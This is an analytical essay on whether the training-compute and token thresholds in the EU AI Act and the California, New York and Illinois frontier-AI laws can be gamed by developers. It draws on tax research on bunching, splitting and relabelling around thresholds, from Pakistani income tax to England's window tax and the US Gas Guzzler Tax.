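# How Gameable Are Token and FLOP Counts as Thresholds for AI Oversight?

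## What token and FLOP counts measure, and which rules use them

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, using software that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Models with more parameters and more training text are generally more capable. Some governments want the developers of the most capable models to test them, report accidents and publish safety plans. To identify these models, the European Union and three American states have each set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and developers whose models exceed it have extra duties. Separately, tax researchers have discussed charging for the text that models process in use, counted in units called tokens.

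A rule based on token or FLOP counts works only to the extent that the count tracks what lawmakers are worried about, and developers have some control over the count.

### Tokens, operations and two kinds of compute

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes as one unit. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and two tokenizers will usually give different counts for the same page. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) puts the training set for OpenAI's GPT-3 at roughly 240 billion tokens and the one for Meta's later Llama 3 at 15 trillion.

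A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The laws use the total number of FLOP, while chip makers quote FLOP per second to describe the speed of their hardware. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model uses to answer requests or carry out tasks. What counts as training compute varies. According to the same article, published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training (the long first stage, on general text) and leave out test runs and later refinement. The EU's AI Act instead uses cumulative compute, which is training compute summed over all the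 stages that must be counted together under a rule.

The developer also sets the size of a token by choosing a tokenizer, whereas an operation is something a chip does regardless of what anyone calls it.

### Two formulas and an example

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, two approximations tie the units together:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
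- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The 2 is there because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Training needs that forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers developers the training formula for estimating their own totals, citing a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues.

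Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the number used for Llama 3, would take 6 × 10^11 parameters × 1.5 × 10^13 tokens = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about one eleventh of the 10^26 that the American states use.

The Commission tolerates errors much larger than 10%. Its guidelines let a developer use any estimation method, provided that the estimate is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. An honest report of 9 × 10^24 could therefore reflect a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the report alone cannot show whether a model this close to the threshold is above or below it.

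The guidelines also allow developers to estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. The Commission's examples assume that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and reaches half of it. At that rate, the run above takes about five million chip-hours, or three weeks on 10,000 chips. An inspector can use this estimate as a cross-check, since chip-hours should show up in electricity and cloud bills as well as in the developer's description of the model.

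In use, the same model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. That is a tiny fraction of the training compute, but the answers add up. The two formulas imply that inference compute overtakes training compute once a model of any size has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For this model, that is 45 trillion tokens, which a hundred million people would reach in 450 days if each got one such answer a day. For widely deployed systems, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds*.

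Both formulas are approximations that ignore the extra computation that very long inputs require. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the parameter count in the formulas should include only those active parameters.

### Which rules use the counts

Lawmakers chose training compute largely because it is convenient. A developer can estimate it before the run starts, an outsider can in principle check it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives all these reasons for using thresholds but is more cautious about the link between compute and danger. More compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly, while practical abilities can arrive in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then rose sharply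 at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The paper recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The European Commission likewise calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is unchanged in the text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the consequences of exceeding it, beginning with a duty to notify the Commission within two weeks.

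California came next, with a threshold ten times higher. Its statute defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act originally had a second test, compute costs above $100 million, but the final version adopted California's scope, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same 10^26 for the amended law. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, which borrows much from the other two laws but adds yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises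 the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois dates in the table come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Rule | Training compute above | Status, December 2026 | What crossing the line triggers | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notification, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | None |
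| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | All frontier developers: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones also: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Over $500 million a year, for the "large" duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large ones also: published safety framework, disclosure statement | Same |
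| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large ones also: disclosure statement from 2027, safety framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 | Same |

The state laws set two thresholds, one for compute and one for revenue. Developers that meet only the compute threshold have fairly light duties. California's basic transparency report, for example, covers such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The heavier duties apply only to developers that also meet the $500 million revenue threshold, which counts affiliates' revenue. A small company could therefore train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and never need a safety framework under California's law.

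The EU AI Act has a single threshold, 10^25 FLOP, but it can be overridden in both directions. A provider above it can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The US state definitions have no such provision, so a developer that brings its count under 10^26 is outside them. A low count therefore helps a developer more in the US than in Europe, where it removes only a presumption.

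The number of developers affected is changing quickly. In July 2026 only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, with about 30 projected by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. There is currently no federal threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a federal law.

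All these thresholds count training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes obligations on inference.

Tokens barely appear in existing law. Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists the size of the training data, "for example measured through tokens", as one factor the Commission weighs when it designates a model, but it sets no token threshold. So far, tokens appear mainly in tax proposals. Faivre and Cen report that the economists Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes on tokens and compute, among other tax bases, as a response to economic value shifting towards capital. They also warn that a careless AI tax invites gaming.

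### Gaming, and four neighbours it is easy to confuse

The base of a tax or rule is the quantity it counts. Gaming means lowering the base without a matching fall in what the rule is meant to track, so identifying it requires knowing the rule's purpose. The AI Act's purpose is fairly explicit, since the European Commission's *Recital 111* says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A token tax is harder to judge because its purpose varies between proposals. Suppose a developer adopts a tokenizer that packs the same text into fewer tokens. If the tax is meant to make up for lost payroll taxes, the change looks like gaming, because the model does the same work for fewer taxed units. If the tax is meant to discourage electricity use, fewer tokens probably mean somewhat less computation, so part of the fall reflects lower electricity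 use.

A developer facing a threshold can respond in five ways. Suppose it plans to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but would prefer to stay under the EU's threshold.

It could train on 10 trillion tokens instead. The count would fall to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would be weaker. I call this *real reduction*. It isn't gaming, because although the rule would no longer cover the model, there would also be less reason to cover it.

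It could also make the same cut and recover the lost capability from something the rule does not count, a method called *substitution of an uncounted input*. One possible substitute is inference, since a model can sample many answers or reason at greater length before it replies. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 with enough extra inference. Another is distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a stronger one. The Commission's guidelines do not count the teacher's own training toward the student's total.

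*Splitting* divides one activity into several, each below the threshold. The pieces might be training runs presented as separate models, or companies that each own part of the work. *Relabelling* moves an activity into a category that the rule excludes. For instance, the guidelines exclude purely diagnostic work, so a developer that recorded part of its training as diagnostic would be relabelling. *Misreporting* is giving the authority a false number.

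These call for different defences. An auditor with full access to the developer's records would catch misreporting, and probably most relabelling, because the records would not match the report. With substitution, the same auditor could find every figure correct. Whether an audit would catch splitting depends on whether the rule says which pieces to count together.

Efficiency gains complicate this sorting. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimated that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, though the estimate is a few years old and the pace may well have changed since. At that rate, if a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, developers could match it nine months later with 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. On a literal reading, this meets the definition of gaming, because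 the count fell while capability stayed the same. But developers would look for these savings even without a threshold, because compute costs money.

An honest efficiency gain differs from gaming in what the developer would have done without the threshold, and no measurement of the model can reveal that. In both cases, a regulator would see a strong model with a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the developer's own engineers might struggle to say which it was, since they could have chosen a cheaper method both to save money and to stay under the threshold.

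A model that falls outside the rule but is as capable as those it covers poses the same risk whatever the developer's motive, but the motive affects how the rule should be repaired. If methods have improved across the industry, the threshold is out of date and should be changed. Article 51 tells the European Commission to amend its thresholds when "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" require it, and California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If developers are deliberately avoiding the threshold, however, a new number mostly gives them a new limit to avoid, and the better repair is to count more of the inputs or assess capabilities directly. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission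 had not committed to one, and that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

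## Tax records: how people and firms cluster below thresholds

Nobody can observe what a particular developer would have done without a threshold. Tax economists have the same problem with individual taxpayers, so they study many taxpayers at once. Suppose a tax authority monitors firms more closely once they report sales above €6 million. A single firm that reports €5.95 million may really have sold that much. But if far more firms report €5.95 million than €5.7 million or €6.05 million, the closer monitoring is the likely reason. Economists call this clustering on the favourable side of a threshold *bunching*.

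The expected amount of bunching depends on the kind of threshold. At a *kink*, only the tax rate on income above the threshold changes, so someone who earns one euro over it pays slightly more tax on that euro. At a *notch*, the total tax bill jumps, so the same euro can cost thousands. The compute thresholds are notches, because a training run that ends just above one can trigger a whole set of duties at once.

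### Estimating the distribution without a threshold

A basic bunching study needs only a list of reported amounts. The researcher sorts them into narrow bins and counts the taxpayers in each. Far from the threshold, the counts usually rise or fall smoothly, so the researcher fits a smooth curve through those bins and extends it across the bins near the threshold. The extended curve estimates the *counterfactual distribution*, the one that would exist without the threshold. Comparing it with the real counts gives the number of extra taxpayers just below the threshold and the number missing just above.

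Dividing the excess by the height of the curve converts it into an amount of money. If the curve predicts 100 firms for every €10,000 of sales, and there are 500 extra firms below the threshold, the excess equals the number of firms that would normally report sales up to €50,000 above the threshold. Economists interpret the €50,000 as the average cut in reported sales, counting firms that did not respond as zeros.

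The curve is the method's weak point, because the researcher has to decide how many bins to leave out when fitting it. If responses reach beyond those bins, the curve bends towards the distortion it is supposed to measure. Round numbers also complicate the estimate, because people like to report them and legislators like to set thresholds at them. In the Pakistani records discussed below, almost 60% of self-employed people reported their income in even thousands. Compute has the same problem, because a developer that rounds its estimate to the nearest power of ten could arrive at 10^25 without considering the law.

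### The range that nobody should choose

A notch also gives a prediction that does not depend on how much taxpayers care about money. Take a *proportional notch*, where crossing the threshold raises the tax rate on all of a person's income. Call the threshold z\*, the rate at or below it t, and the increase Δt. Someone who earns exactly z\* keeps (1 − t) × z\*. Someone who earns Δz more keeps (1 − t − Δt) × (z\* + Δz). Setting the two equal and solving gives the point where the second person has caught up:

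Δz / z\* = Δt / (1 − t − Δt)

Suppose the average tax rate rises from 10% to 15% when income passes 100,000. A person earning exactly 100,000 keeps 90,000. If they earn one unit more, they keep about 85,000, and they do not get back to 90,000 until they earn 105,882. Economists call the incomes in between the *dominated range*, because anyone in it could take home more and work less by dropping to the threshold. The width of this range is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%, of the threshold.

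Even people who place no value on free time have a reason to leave the dominated range. People who do value it will cut their earnings to the threshold from even higher incomes, since they save effort as well as tax. The response should therefore reach at least 5.9% above the threshold. A kink has no dominated range, because earning more before tax still means keeping more after it.

### Pakistan: large responses and many people who do nothing

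*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) tested these predictions on Pakistan's income tax, using every personal return for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. Each bracket's rate applied to the taxpayer's whole income, so every bracket boundary was a notch. Self-employed people faced thirteen notches as their rate rose from 0% to 25%. Wage earners had a separate schedule.

The self-employed bunched below every notch the researchers examined closely, and larger rate increases produced more bunching. The cluster below the notch at 300,000 rupees, where the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, was larger than the one below 200,000, where it rose by one point. Among people who did not report round thousands, the number of extra taxpayers in each cluster was 16 to 44 times the number normally found in one narrow income bin.

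The dominated ranges should have been empty, but 50% to 80% of the self-employed people whom the curve placed there stayed, as did about 90% of the wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, meaning anything that stops people from acting on an incentive. They infer that without frictions the bunching would be two to five times larger for the self-employed and ten times larger for wage earners. First-time filers and less sophisticated taxpayers were more likely to stay in a dominated range, so ignorance of the rules probably explains much of the inaction. That inaction is a poor guide to how companies that train frontier models would behave, because their lawyers know where the thresholds are.

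The notches produced large clusters even though the self-employed were not especially sensitive to tax. Kleven and Waseem estimate underlying elasticities of about 0.1 to 0.3, which means that if people keep 10% more of each extra rupee, they report only 1% to 3% more income.

A 2008 reform supports that reading. It let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one with kinks, which in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. The clusters at the old notches disappeared, and any bunching at the new kinks was not statistically significant. If the same holds for AI developers, duties that phase in gradually with compute would give them much less reason to stop at a particular amount.

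### Spain: a threshold that brings more auditors

Nobody's tax rate rises at 10^25 FLOP. What rises is scrutiny, so the closest tax parallels are thresholds that bring a closer watch.

*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) studies a revenue threshold in Spain. In 1995 the Spanish tax authority set up a special unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual operating revenue. Firms on either side of the threshold face the same main tax schedules, file the same paperwork and go through the same computer cross-checks, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified.

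The study used the accounts of 285,570 firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. In every year, firms clearly clustered just below €6 million. Firms that would otherwise have been just above €6 million cut their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%. That average includes firms that did not respond to the threshold; among those that did, the estimated cut was between €276,000 and €520,000, or up to 8.7% of revenue.

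Spain also had a revenue threshold below which firms qualified for a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower. It was raised several times, from €1.5 million to €8 million, and the researchers found no bunching at any of these levels. Since firms did bunch below the special unit's threshold, they conclude that many saw the unit as a potentially large cost. The contrast is perhaps less striking than it looks, because the lower rate was worth little. Reported taxable profit averaged about 5% of revenue among firms outside the unit, so a firm with €6 million in revenue would save €15,000 a year at most. A firm hiding much more than that from the tax authority had more reason to avoid auditors than to seek the lower rate.

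The response also depended on what auditors could find. Sales to other businesses are easier to trace, because the buyer records the purchase to claim a deduction. In sectors such as metal manufacturing and transport, which sell less than 10% of their output to consumers, the average cut was between €110,000 and €150,000. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels, which sell mostly to consumers, it was €60,000 to €70,000. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez argue that more auditors only worry firms whose records would reveal evasion. Large training runs also leave plenty of records. By this logic, a compute threshold backed by a competent inspectorate would cause more bunching than one that nobody enforces, so a lack of bunching could be a sign of weak enforcement.

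The threshold stayed at €6 million for the whole period while the economy grew. The number of firms above it rose from 11,107 to 34,923, but the unit's staff hardly grew. A fixed compute threshold has the same weakness when training runs get larger every year.

### US charities: a threshold that brings a longer form

The economist Benjamin Marx studied a much milder burden in *The Cost of Requiring Charities to Report Financial Information* (2018). Before 2008, a US charity with gross receipts of up to $100,000 and modest assets could file a short annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Charities with higher receipts had to file the full Form 990. Charities pay no income tax, so the main burden of crossing the threshold was the extra paperwork. Marx cites official estimates of 164 hours for the short form and 260 for the long one. At $13 an hour, near the low end of pay for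 this work, the extra time costs roughly $1,300. A charity with receipts of $101,000 would then have been better off raising $1,000 less.

The standard method is misleading here for two reasons. First, a charity that holds back this year starts next year from a lower level. If the threshold stays in place, charities accumulate below it and become scarcer far above it, in bins that the researcher treats as unaffected. Second, some charities respond to the threshold by filing late or not at all, so they are missing from the data.

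To deal with both problems, Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, followed individual charities from year to year and compared their growth rates. A charity with receipts of $80,000 reaches the threshold if it grows by 25%, while one with $50,000 would still be well below it after the same growth. If charities of both sizes would grow in similar ways without a threshold, the smaller ones show how often the larger ones would have grown by about 25%.

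Among charities that would otherwise have moved from below the threshold to just above it, 2.6% bunched below it and another 8.0% disappeared from the data. Among those that would otherwise have grown well past it, 9.3% disappeared. The dynamic method estimated an average cut in reported receipts of $403, compared with $753 under the standard method. The standard method therefore overstated the bunching and did not measure the larger response, disappearance from the data. According to Marx's earlier paper, the missing charities were absent for about a year and a half on average.

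A developer can stop publishing its compute figures in response to a threshold, and anyone looking for bunching in the remaining published figures would miss that response.

Only 0.5% of charities that had already been above the threshold bunched, compared with 2.6% of newcomers. Marx takes this as a sign that part of the cost comes only once, when a charity first sets up the accounts it needs. AI developers probably face a similar one-time cost. A developer needs a safety framework, evaluation staff and a relationship with the regulator for its first model above a threshold, and can reuse most of that for its second. A company that is already covered therefore has less to gain from keeping its next model small.

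Holding back to stay below the threshold also had lasting effects. Without the threshold, about 40% of the charities approaching it should have been above it a year later. The threshold lowered that share by 5.3 percentage points, and in each of the following eleven years the share was still 1.2 to 2.2 points lower than it should have been. The IRS raised the threshold from $100,000 to $1 million for 2008, but Marx (2012), in *Regulatory Hurdles and Growth of Charitable Organizations*, found as many extra charities just below $100,000 that year as before, perhaps because some had not noticed the change.

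### Doing less or only reporting less

A cluster below a threshold could reflect either real reduction or gaming, a distinction made in the first section. All three studies needed extra evidence to tell the two apart, and they reached different conclusions.

The evidence for charities comes from a $500,000 threshold that applied only in 2009. That year, charities near the threshold were 10.1 percentage points less likely than expected to report more than that amount. The threshold changed again the next year, so charities that had only hidden receipts in 2009 could have returned to reporting them normally, and those that had postponed income would have reported extra. Instead, the group remained about two percentage points less likely to exceed $500,000 in later years. Marx concludes that some charities actually gave up income, though the estimates do not rule out some misreporting too.

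The Spanish firms look worse because their reported costs suggest false reporting. If they had only produced less to stay under €6 million, firms above the line should have reported higher spending on both materials and wages, relative to revenue, than firms below it. Wages did jump at the line, but spending on materials dropped, as would happen if firms below the line exaggerated their purchases and paid some wages off the books. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez say that the pattern does not prove cause and effect, but it rules out lower production as the full explanation.

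Taxpayers in Pakistan responded to tax thresholds both by changing what they earned and by changing what they reported. Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with what employers reported, and estimate that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. They also found that people relabelled income. Anyone who got more than half their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it, and more taxpayers than expected reported a share just under half.

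For compute, the equivalent of the Spanish test would be to compare a model's FLOP count with a second measure, its capability. If a developer really reduced training compute to stay below the threshold, its models just below it should be correspondingly weaker. Unusually capable models there would suggest that something other than counted training compute had made up the difference, although a general improvement in methods would produce much the same pattern.

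### Why real clusters are blurred

Real clusters are spread out, although the simplest theory predicts that everyone who bunches lands exactly on the threshold and that the range just above a notch is empty. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) explains the spread with a model in which people can choose only the best of a scattered set of opportunities, such as contracts or jobs, rather than any income they like. Around a kink, the model produces a cluster shaped like a tent, with a sharp peak and long sides. Around a notch, the cluster is lopsided. Most people spread out below the threshold, but a few remain in the dominated range just above it because their next-best opportunity is too far down.

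The blur causes errors in the standard method. Some of the cluster spills into the bins used to fit the curve, which raises the curve and makes the excess look smaller. In simulations where Anagol and colleagues knew the true elasticity, the standard method understated it by up to half. Its 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more than 90% of the time, when they should miss it only 5% of the time. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, found that Kleven and Waseem's correction for people who do nothing overstates the elasticity when frictions blur the cluster. The tenfold figure for Pakistani wage earners therefore deserves some caution, though the raw clusters are not in doubt.

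In South African tax records, the same researchers found that small firms with paid tax practitioners bunched more tightly than firms without them, perhaps because they could target the threshold more precisely. They also found that both individuals and firms treated the point where tax first becomes payable as a notch, even though it is legally only a kink. This might be because making any payment is a hassle, or because people wrongly believe that the tax applies to their whole income. Either way, people can respond to a burden larger than the tax set by law.

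An AI developer can target a spot just below a threshold far more precisely than a shopkeeper can. It knows its model's parameter count and its rate of computation, and it can stop a training run at almost any point. It has to choose the model's size and reserve chips months ahead, which limits its flexibility, but it can probably still finish at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP if it wants to.

### What a compute threshold should do: an illustration

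The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how far above a compute threshold a developer would still be tempted to cut back. The dollar amounts here are invented to show what the answer depends on.

Suppose that the value of a model grows with the logarithm of its training compute, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Let v be the value of one unit of natural-log compute, C\* the threshold, and F the total cost of crossing it. A developer that planned to use C and cuts back to C\* loses v × ln(C / C\*) and saves F. Cutting back pays only if the loss is smaller than the saving, which means only if

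C < C\* × exp(F / v)

Suppose doubling the compute is worth $100 million to the developer, which makes v about $144 million. If crossing the threshold costs $5 million, the developer cuts back only if its planned run is less than 3.5% above the threshold. If crossing costs $100 million, as much as a doubling is worth, it cuts back from any plan up to twice the threshold, which would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU's rule.

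This is the compute version of the dominated range, and it is also a minimum, because it ignores what the developer saves by doing less. The formula suits a developer that has already paid for its chips and has no other use for them. A developer that rents chips by the hour, or can put them to other work, also saves money on compute when it shrinks a run. Such a developer would normally plan a run up to the size at which the last dollar of compute earns back just a dollar. Trimming that plan a little loses hardly more than it saves, so even a small F can justify a fairly large cut.

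The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the developer has already paid for the chips but recovers half of the lost value at no cost from something the rule does not count. Each entry shows the largest planned run, as a multiple of the threshold, that the developer would profit from cutting back.

| Cost of crossing | Chips already paid for | Developer also saves the unused compute | Half the lost value recovered from uncounted inputs |
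|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1.035 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| $20 million | 1.15 | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| $50 million | 1.41 | 2.63 | 2 |
| $100 million | 2 | 4.31 | 4 |

These numbers rest on several assumptions. The range depends on the cost of crossing relative to the value of a doubling, so if a doubling were worth $1 billion, a crossing cost of $100 million would give a range of only 7% in the first case. The logarithm is a guess about markets as well as models. If customers overwhelmingly choose the best model, a small cut could cost a leading developer far more than the formula implies, which would shrink the range, while a developer with no hope of leading might lose very little.

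F is also hard to estimate. It includes staff time, audits, release delays, the risk of fines, and having to disclose information the company would rather keep private. Under the American state laws, F should be small for a company below the revenue threshold. In Europe, a developer that cuts back to stay below the threshold may not save all of F, since the Commission may designate its model anyway.

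The last column relaxes the most important assumption for the rest of this subject, that developers can't recover any of the value they lose by cutting training compute. Recovering half of that value doubles the exponent, and recovering 90% multiplies it by ten. With 90% recovered, a crossing cost of only $5 million would justify a developer cutting back from 41% above the threshold, even if it had already paid for the chips. How far developers would go to stay under a threshold therefore depends heavily on how well distillation, extra inference and other uncounted inputs can replace training compute.

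Researchers could not measure such a response the way they did in Spain or Pakistan. The Commission tolerates a 30% error in compute estimates, which would hide any clustering within a range of 3.5%. Only about 30 models are expected above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, which is too few to fit a smooth curve and measure a gap from it. The absence of a visible cluster would therefore be very weak evidence about whether developers were limiting compute to stay below the threshold.

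## Tax history: splitting, relabelling and redesign around a defined base

When tax authorities count income or sales, they measure something close to what they care about. Floating-point operations are only a proxy for a model's capabilities. Governments have used many other proxies over the centuries, including the number of windows, the size of companies and the weight of cars. People responded by changing the proxy, sometimes leaving themselves much worse off, and often did not change what it was meant to measure.

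### Counting windows to tax wealth

In 1696 England began to tax houses by their number of windows, as a way of taxing property. A house with many windows usually belonged to someone with money, and an assessor could count the windows from the street. An earlier tax on hearths had the same purpose, but people resented collectors having to enter their homes to count the fireplaces.

From 1747 to 1757, a household with up to nine windows paid no window tax. A household with ten paid 6 pence for every window, so the tenth window added 5 shillings to its tax, or a little over 1% of an average year's income. The rate per window rose again at 15 and 20 windows. Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, collected the tax records of 496 houses from those years, mostly in the market town of Ludlow. The table shows the share of houses with each number of windows around the three thresholds.

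| Rate rises at | Two windows below | One window below | At the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 windows | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 15 windows | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 windows | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The two samples come from different counties, so the tax may not explain the whole gap. But Oates and Schwab quote the historian Dorothy George, who wrote that when the tax reached seven-window houses in 1766, the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds.

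Bricking up a tenth window was gaming in the sense used here, because the family was no poorer than before, even though the window was really gone and an honest assessor would have found nothing wrong. In a simulation fitted to the Ludlow data, the tax reduced the average number of windows per house from 16.2 to 14.1, and households' losses beyond the tax they paid came to 13.4% of the revenue. The households that stopped at nine windows gave up light and air, and the government collected no window tax from them.

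Some householders avoided the window tax more cheaply, by boarding up windows until the collector had gone or by putting a few sacks of grain in a room to pass it off as storage. In 1747 Parliament responded to the boarding-up with a fine of 20 shillings for every window reopened without notice, which was 20 to 40 times the tax on it. Oates and Schwab think the fine worked, which is one reason they trust the window counts from the following decade.

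Fines could not correct the window tax's poor choice of base. Adam Smith complained that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500. The definition of "window" also caused problems. In 1848, for example, a Cambridge professor was paying tax on a hole in his coal cellar wall.

### One company or several

Homeowners had to live with fewer windows to reduce their window tax, but a company can sometimes lower its sales on paper and keep all of its business by dividing it between two legal entities.

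Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in April 1989. A firm normally owed 3% of its sales, less the tax it had already paid on its purchases. To spare small businesses the bookkeeping, the law let companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) assume that purchases made up 80% of sales, whatever the true figure. They owed 3% of the remaining 20%, or 0.6% of sales.

The assumption was generous to most industries. A manufacturer with sales of 500 million yen and actual purchases of 65% of sales would owe 3% of 175 million yen, or 5.25 million yen, under the ordinary rules, but only 3 million yen under the simplified scheme. A manufacturer with sales of one billion yen wouldn't qualify for the scheme, but if it split into two equal companies, each would save 2.25 million yen a year.

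Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared about 14,000 listed companies and affiliates from 1988 with about 16,000 from 1990. After adjusting for changes in industry and other characteristics, he found more companies in 1990 with sales just below the 500 million yen threshold and fewer with sales between about 560 million and 1.08 billion. Companies in that higher range benefit most from splitting, because dividing in two can bring nearly all of their sales under the threshold. When Onji repeated the comparison for 1998 and 2000, after the threshold had moved, he found no change around 500 million yen.

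He then estimated that the tax explained 10.7% to 12.7% of the subsidiaries that corporate groups founded between July 1988 and March 1991. Savings of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company were enough to prompt groups to set them up. The trucking group S-Line, for instance, founded a subsidiary in November 1988 with the same address, telephone number and company representative as one of its existing companies. Together the two had sales of 529 million yen, which would have put a single company 29 million yen over the limit.

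Japanese law had a rule against this. It treated a new company as part of its parent if, among other conditions, related parties held its shares closely and the founders had paid for it with assets rather than cash, so founders could avoid the rule by paying cash. Even a subsidiary that met the conditions counted separately in later years if it belonged to a different industry category from its parent. Groups seem to have split off their transport divisions most readily, probably because a delivery fleet can run almost independently of a factory.

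Onji also found that industries with more to gain from the scheme did not show a stronger shift in company sizes. This fits less well with splitting, though he suggests that their businesses may have been harder to divide. Splitting accounted for only about 3.4% of the revenue that Japan lost through its special treatment of small businesses, and nearly all the rest went to companies that would have qualified anyway.

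### Cars designed around a number

Fuel economy is a much better stand-in than windows. The US Gas Guzzler Tax is meant to save fuel and applies to cars rated below 22.5 miles per gallon. It rises in steps, so the tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4.

In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) examined the models subject to the tax from 1991 to 2009, when every step in the tax fell at a rating ending in .5. They found 150 models with ratings ending in .5, on the lower-tax side of a step, and 99 with ratings ending in .4. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Cars efficient enough to avoid the tax showed no such pattern, and neither did light trucks, which are exempt.

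Manufacturers can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon late in a car's development with low-friction lubricants, a panel that smooths the air flow under the car or a change to the engine's software. Most of these changes save a little fuel, so the reductions are partly real, but they are only just large enough to reach the threshold. Other changes may improve test results more than mileage on the road. Some cars with manual gearboxes force the driver from first gear straight into fourth at certain speeds, and drivers can buy kits that claim to disable the feature. The test also overstated mileage for cars in general. From 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency cut the results on consumer labels by 10% for city driving and 22% for highway driving, because drivers kept reporting worse mileage.

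Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars because heavier cars use more fuel. Under the standard in force until 2008, a car that weighed 1,510 kg had a target of 13 km per litre, while one that weighed 1,520 kg had a target of 10.5. A manufacturer whose lighter car fell short of 13 could therefore qualify for the lower target by adding 10 kg instead of improving the engine.

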